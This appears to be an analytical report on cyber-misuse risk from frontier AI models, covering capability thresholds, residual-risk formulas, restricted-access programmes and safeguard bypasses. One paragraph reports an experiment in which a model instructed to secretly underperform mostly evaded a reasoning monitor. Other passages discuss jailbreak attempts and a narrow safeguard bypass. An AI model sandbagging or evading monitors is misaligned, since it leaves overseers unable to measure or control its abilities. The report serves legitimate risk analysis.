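A developer that waits until a model reaches the threshold may have no safeguards ready when it does. It needs to act at a lower score:

score at which to act = threshold − expected gain per month × (months until the next test + months needed to prepare)

A score well below the threshold can already be too high, because models may improve before new safeguards are ready. GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber came out about three months apart and scored 32.1% and 48.5% on ExploitGym, a gain of about 5.5 percentage points a month. If a developer tested every three months and took two months to build safeguards, scores could rise about 27 points in that time at the same rate. With a threshold of 60%, the developer would have to act at about 33%. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and progress comes in jumps, so a careful developer would assume a faster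 rate than the average.

OpenAI's experience suggests that its margin was too small. On 9 July it published the system card that rated GPT-5.6 as High, and 29 days later it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It then had to pause internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, and it later delayed parts of the model's release while it strengthened the safeguards. Pausing was sensible, but with a larger margin the controls would have been in place before OpenAI needed them.

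The margin should also allow for abilities that the tests don't bring out, including any that a model hides by deliberately performing badly. A threshold on test scores is useful only if the model does its best, and that is getting harder to verify. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it hid anything in the cyber tests.

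### The case for simple capability triggers

With so many choices to make, a developer might reasonably prefer a simple rule, such as "if the model can write a full exploit chain for a current browser without help, don't release it without strong safeguards". One advantage of such a rule over a limit on estimated losses is that it can be applied faster. OpenAI formed its doubts about Astra from a few days of tests and the opinions of experts, and announced them the next day. GovAI's survey, by contrast, took about half a year.

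A trigger, such as staff watching the model write a working exploit, is also harder for a developer to dispute than a risk estimate. The company that makes the estimate usually profits from the release, and it can choose among many defensible inputs. Given estimates of 4% and 90% for criminal groups' willingness to release a worm, a developer could pick the lower one in good faith and bring its total far below the limit.

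The uncertainty of the estimates supports the same conclusion. When the top of a range is 200 times the bottom, whether a model passes may depend more on who made the estimate than on the model itself.

The main disadvantage is that a trigger can be set at the wrong level. A developer that chooses one by intuition may restrict a model that would have done little harm, or release a dangerous one because it fell just short of the trigger. Triggers also become outdated when other companies' models pass them. Even a simply worded trigger still requires judgement, as the argument over what counts as "many hardened" systems shows.

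The most promising approach is for a developer to use a risk model in advance to choose where the trigger should be, then test each new language model against it. The developer, or preferably somebody outside the company, can then argue about the risk model's uncertain inputs before anyone knows which language model will be affected or how much money is at stake.

GovAI's formula for worms makes this fairly easy to try. Suppose a developer will accept a marginal loss of $1 billion a year, an attack costs $10 billion and the model can help with every part of the worm. As before, there is an 85% chance that at least one lone professional is willing to attack, and about a 4% chance that somebody else would have attacked anyway. If *s* is the share of lone professionals who can write an elite exploit with the model's help, the marginal loss is

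0.96 × 0.85 × *s* × $10 billion ≈ *s* × $8.2 billion

This reaches $1 billion when *s* is about 12%, so the developer should act at roughly half the 25% in the Elite Exploit Uplift condition, even without a margin for progress.

But if ten lone professionals are willing to attack and their abilities are independent, the chance that at least one can write the exploit is 1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰, and the loss reaches $1 billion when *s* is only about 1%. No affordable trial could reliably detect such a small share. If 100 professionals each worked for three months, there would still be about a one in three chance that none of them succeeded. A developer that takes this version seriously would have to base its trigger on what the model can do by itself, because it can't wait for a trial with people.

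## How much risk remains when access is restricted?

Halstead and Righetti's $1 billion to $10 billion a year assumes that anyone can download the model and use it without safeguards. If a company instead sells access and blocks dangerous requests, the loss that remains is the residual risk, which is a sum over the classes of attacker:

residual risk = Σᵢ (marginal riskᵢ × share that safeguards fail to preventᵢ)

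The symbol Σ means the sum of the terms for all the classes. The marginal risk of a class is the loss its members would add if they had the model without safeguards.

Quoting one block rate for all attackers can be badly misleading. In the table, which uses invented numbers, safeguards stop most beginners but very few state attackers. The calculation assumes that blocking a given share of a class's attempts prevents the same share of the losses that class causes.

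| Attackers | Attempts at misuse | Share blocked | Added loss without safeguards | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and lone professionals | 9,500 | 95% | $600 million | $30 million |
| Criminal groups | 450 | 60% | $300 million | $120 million |
| States | 50 | 10% | $100 million | $90 million |
| All | 10,000 | 93% | $1 billion | $240 million |

The safeguards block 93% of all attempts, but the remaining losses are more than three times the $70 million that this percentage would suggest. This is because beginners make nearly all the attempts, while groups and states cause most of the remaining loss.

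A block rate for single requests is even harder to interpret. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests and each rewording has an independent chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. But writing an exploit usually takes many requests. If an attacker needs 20 requests in a row to get through, and each has an independent 50% chance, the chance of finishing is about one in a million. The developer may also notice the failed attempts and close the account. None of these safeguards stop an attacker who steals the model itself.

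### Three ways to release the same model

GovAI's survey asked how the release policy would change the risk of a worm that costs at least $10 billion, assuming that the model meets the Elite Exploit Uplift condition. Halstead and Righetti compared an open-weight release without refusals to two restricted ones:

- The developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and defends it against attempts to get around the refusals.
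- The public gets that same restricted version, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security researchers get one without refusals. After four months, the developer releases the model with open weights and no safeguards.

The median expert and the median superforecaster expected both policies to reduce the risk compared with immediate open release. Respondents disagreed widely about the size of the reduction, and some expected only a small one.

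They were comparing total risk, so a given reduction in it would prevent a larger share of the harm that the model adds. Suppose a policy halved the chance of such a worm, which the median expert put at 41%, to 20.5%. Since the baseline was about 12%, the chance added by the model would fall from 29 percentage points to about 9, a reduction of more than two thirds.

Respondents generally thought that refusals would mostly affect hobbyists and lone professionals, because more capable attackers could get past them. Anyone who expects most worms to come from lone professionals should therefore think refusals very effective, while someone more worried about criminal groups or states should not. Respondents disagreed a great deal about which attackers to worry about, as their earlier estimates of willingness showed, and this probably explains part of their disagreement about how effective refusals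 are.

Many respondents also worried that a capable group would steal the model, remove its safety training and sell elite exploits as a service. Halstead and Righetti had told them to assume security that could probably stop an individual hacker making a moderate effort, so a criminal group could well succeed. The lone professionals would then get their exploits from the thieves instead of the developer. Keeping the model on the developer's servers lets the developer look for suspicious patterns of use, but respondents pointed out that a criminal's use can look much like a legitimate researcher's.

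Several respondents doubted that the four-month head start was long enough, given how much software defenders have to protect, and some argued that the open release at the end would cancel most of the benefit. Halstead and Righetti's own estimates support the first doubt. They think owners install 90% of the patches for widely used software within about two weeks to three months. A flaw found in the first month would mostly be patched by the time attackers got the model, but one found in the fourth month might not be. They also expect defenders to benefit more from new software that developers have checked with AI before release, but only starting 6 to 12 months after the tools become available.

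Refusals also stop defenders from using the model to look for flaws. Halstead and Righetti don't say which policy is best, because that depends on whether attackers or defenders would gain more from unrestricted use.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview began much like the four-month head start. The company launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, and about 50 partners had access to the model during the first month. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had held Mythos back for four months, according to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). The first public version came only two months after the April announcement, so Amodei was presumably counting from an earlier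 date.

The policy in GovAI's survey ended in an open-weight release, but Anthropic followed Glasswing's head start with a public version that had safeguards instead. GovAI didn't ask its respondents about this combination. It removes one of their main objections, at least until somebody steals the model or builds a similar one.

The evidence that Glasswing reduced risk consists mostly of flaws found and fixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The Firefox fixes are some of the best evidence available, because browser fixes reach most users quickly.

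Open-source projects were much slower. By 22 May, their maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Security researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, so it was still early, but the ledger figures from November suggest that time alone didn't solve the problem.

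The flaws may also have been less serious than the totals imply. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for the flaws in Anthropic's ledger that have both. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Holding back a model gives defenders less of a lead if its findings wait in a queue while other people discover the same flaws.

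The security expert Bruce Schneier is harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing details. Anthropic says it withholds them because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. That is a good reason to keep a particular flaw secret, but a company can still publish totals that outsiders can reconcile. Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Even if he is right, ExploitBench showed that Mythos had a large lead in exploiting them, which was Anthropic's main reason for holding the model back.

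Nobody can count the attacks that Glasswing prevented, because nobody can tell from these totals which flaws attackers would otherwise have used. Access was also not perfectly controlled. The Week's *AI arms race* reports that Anthropic confirmed it was investigating how a group of users had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems.

### The release and suspension of Fable

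In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of a model like Mythos. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it put Claude Fable 5 on sale to everyone and released Claude Mythos 5 only to trusted Glasswing partners. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and Mythos 5 has fewer.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards. Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful security tasks and also uses smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to scan each conversation and block anything that looks like such a task. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that someone who gets slightly past the limit still reaches only harmless material. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

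Before the release, Anthropic's staff, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. This is good evidence that an ordinary criminal would struggle to get past the safeguards, but weaker evidence about a state that can put a large team on the problem for months. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

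On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government banned foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. They had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

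When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, much older model. If that is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, and closing it prevented almost no loss. This account comes from Anthropic, whose product the government had stopped, and the government's order gave no details of its concern. But the claim is specific, and anyone with the Amazon report could check it.

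The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies on 26 June, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one known technique, so it can't serve as the block rate in the residual risk formula. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body for AI, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

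Neither side has shown that the suspension reduced risk. It certainly cut off defenders, including the Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everybody. This seems right if the bypass unlocks only what weaker models can already do, but not if it reliably produces elite exploits.

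Anthropic has since proposed scoring bypasses on four criteria: how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. The first two correspond roughly to the marginal risk in the formula, and the other two to the share that gets through. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion.

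### OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's pause

OpenAI gives some customers more access than others. The public can buy its general models, which refuse most advanced security requests. Daybreak, its programme for security work, gives vetted researchers more freedom. Customers in a higher tier, Daybreak Red, can use models trained to refuse less. In November, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers first and planned to extend it to the rest.

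In the earlier comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol completed about 2% of a set of advanced requests and GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95%, which is the clearest evidence that these levels matter. People without approval get much less help, at least if they ask directly. The comparison doesn't measure what a determined attacker could get from the public model by disguising the requests.

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Cyber stays within the limits of an assigned job. Help Net Security reports that the model left a forbidden service alone in 99.93% of tests, and in all of them when it had the safety instructions included in customers' copies. These tests are useful evidence about accidents, but they don't show what happens when an approved customer lies about having permission to attack a system, or when someone steals the customer's password. OpenAI has added protections against stolen credentials, and it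 monitors for work outside a customer's authorisation.

Vetting can't prevent honest mistakes. Calif found the flaws behind its php2shell exploit through Daybreak, then accidentally published a video of the exploit. Some of the risk that remains when access is restricted comes from approved users whose work reaches attackers.

Defenders did gain from the programme. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. But Mozilla's earlier work with Mythos Preview and other strong models had missed these flaws, so defenders may need a head start with each new model.

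In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause was separate from the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* explains. It did not apply to the Fable and Mythos models already on offer.

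Safeguards that were good enough in June might not be good enough for a stronger model. Under the residual risk formula, if the marginal risk of every class quadruples, the share that gets through has to fall to a quarter of what it was to keep the residual risk the same. Amodei doesn't quantify the standard in his explanation, so outsiders can't tell how far the classifiers fell short or how much loss the pause is likely to prevent. The pause is still evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial cost when its own tests go badly.

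### What happens when other models catch up

Holding back a model prevents losses only for as long as attackers can't get something equally good elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withholding a model prevents $5 billion of expected losses a year, and that an equally capable open-weight model appears after eight months. The loss avoided is

$5 billion × 8/12 ≈ $3.3 billion

This estimate treats the open-weight model as useless to attackers until the day it catches up. If open-weight models instead improve steadily, so that the harm they make possible rises evenly from zero to the full amount over the eight months, withholding avoids only half as much, or about $1.7 billion. Withholding avoids more harm if defenders use the eight months to fix flaws, because some of the benefit continues after the open-weight model arrives.

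A competitor's closed model also reduces the benefit of restricting access, but only to the extent that its safeguards fail. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, OpenAI was about to put GPT-5.5 on sale, and the two models' ExploitGym scores turned out to be fairly close with safeguards off. The benefit of Anthropic's decision therefore depended partly on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Once several companies have equally capable models, an attacker can choose whichever is easiest to misuse, so restricting access to one of them reduces the risk much less.

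Most estimates of the delay before others catch up are less than a year. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei estimates the leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. Both estimates come from Anthropic, and they concern general ability or availability, not when attackers can run such a model without safeguards. In the invented example, a gap of 6 to 12 months would be worth $2.5 billion to $5 billion.

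Hacktron's php2shell experiment in October provides more direct evidence. Two frontier models adapted an exploit to a new server, but three open-weight models, all from Chinese companies, couldn't. Each of the three had more than 18 hours, so they didn't fail for lack of time. Money alone doesn't explain the failures either, because Kimi K3.1 Pro used about $120 worth of computing, roughly as much as the two that succeeded. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never completed the first step, which is to get the server to leak part of its memory. GLM 5.3 got further, running code on its own test copy, but couldn't do so on the remote server.

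Hacktron suggests that this gap may have helped prevent mass attacks with php2shell, since most criminals can freely use only open-weight models. The experiment is too small to establish that, with only one task and one published run per model, and Hacktron is a security company rather than an independent tester. A skilled human could also supply what the model lacks, and it isn't publicly known which model, if any, helped the attackers who broke into 25 servers.

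The size of the gap also depends on the task. Hacktron says open-weight models have basically solved finding and exploiting common web flaws, at a fraction of the cost, but found them nearly useless on its hardest problems. If so, withholding a frontier model would do little to prevent ordinary website break-ins but might delay attacks that need a difficult exploit. However, *The Defender's Window*, a report by the consultancy LRQA, cites research suggesting that public models and open-source agent tools, when used by an expert, may come much closer to the restricted models than the publicity implies.

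A better way to measure the gap would be to test each new open-weight model on the same large set of recent flaws, with the same tools and budget, and record how many months open-weight models take to match each frontier model's score. Easy web flaws, browsers and operating systems should be measured separately, because one average gap would be misleading for much the same reason as one average block rate.

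### Defenders without access

The most common complaint about restricted access is that private companies decide who gets to defend themselves. LRQA described Glasswing as open to only about 50 firms, while another scheme, TAC, was open to thousands of verified defenders. The Glasswing list has grown since, but a small hospital or a town council is still unlikely to be on it. Governments can exclude people too. When US officials first allowed Mythos 5 back in June, only US organisations got it, and Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait.

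Glasswing's choice of a few large partners makes sense for widely used software, because when Microsoft or Mozilla fixes a flaw, all its users benefit. But it doesn't help organisations with custom-built software, and these organisations may be the most exposed as exploits get cheaper.

Defenders without access can still use weaker models, which remain useful. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a tool for scanning their own code. In the update that gave this figure, Anthropic counted only 75 patches for the serious open-source flaws it had reported. The two figures cover different kinds of flaws, but they suggest that having staff who can fix the code often matters more than having the best model to search it. Anthropic also lets security professionals apply to use its public models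 without some of the safeguards.

The strongest case against restriction is the harm to defenders who have the staff but can't get approval, or whose legitimate work the classifiers keep blocking. Their losses belong in the calculation, because a developer that counts only blocked attacks will always conclude that stricter safeguards are better. If the safeguards in the table at the start prevented $760 million of losses but stopped defenders from preventing $200 million of other losses, the net benefit would be $560 million.

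*Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, from the policy research group IAPS, proposes that developers plan access from the start by assessing what a new model could do for defenders as well as attackers, then choosing how widely to offer it. Some defenders would get access even under the strictest option. This would help, but someone still has to decide which defenders qualify. Developers have little reason to approve a small organisation, because vetting it costs money and a mistaken approval would embarrass them.
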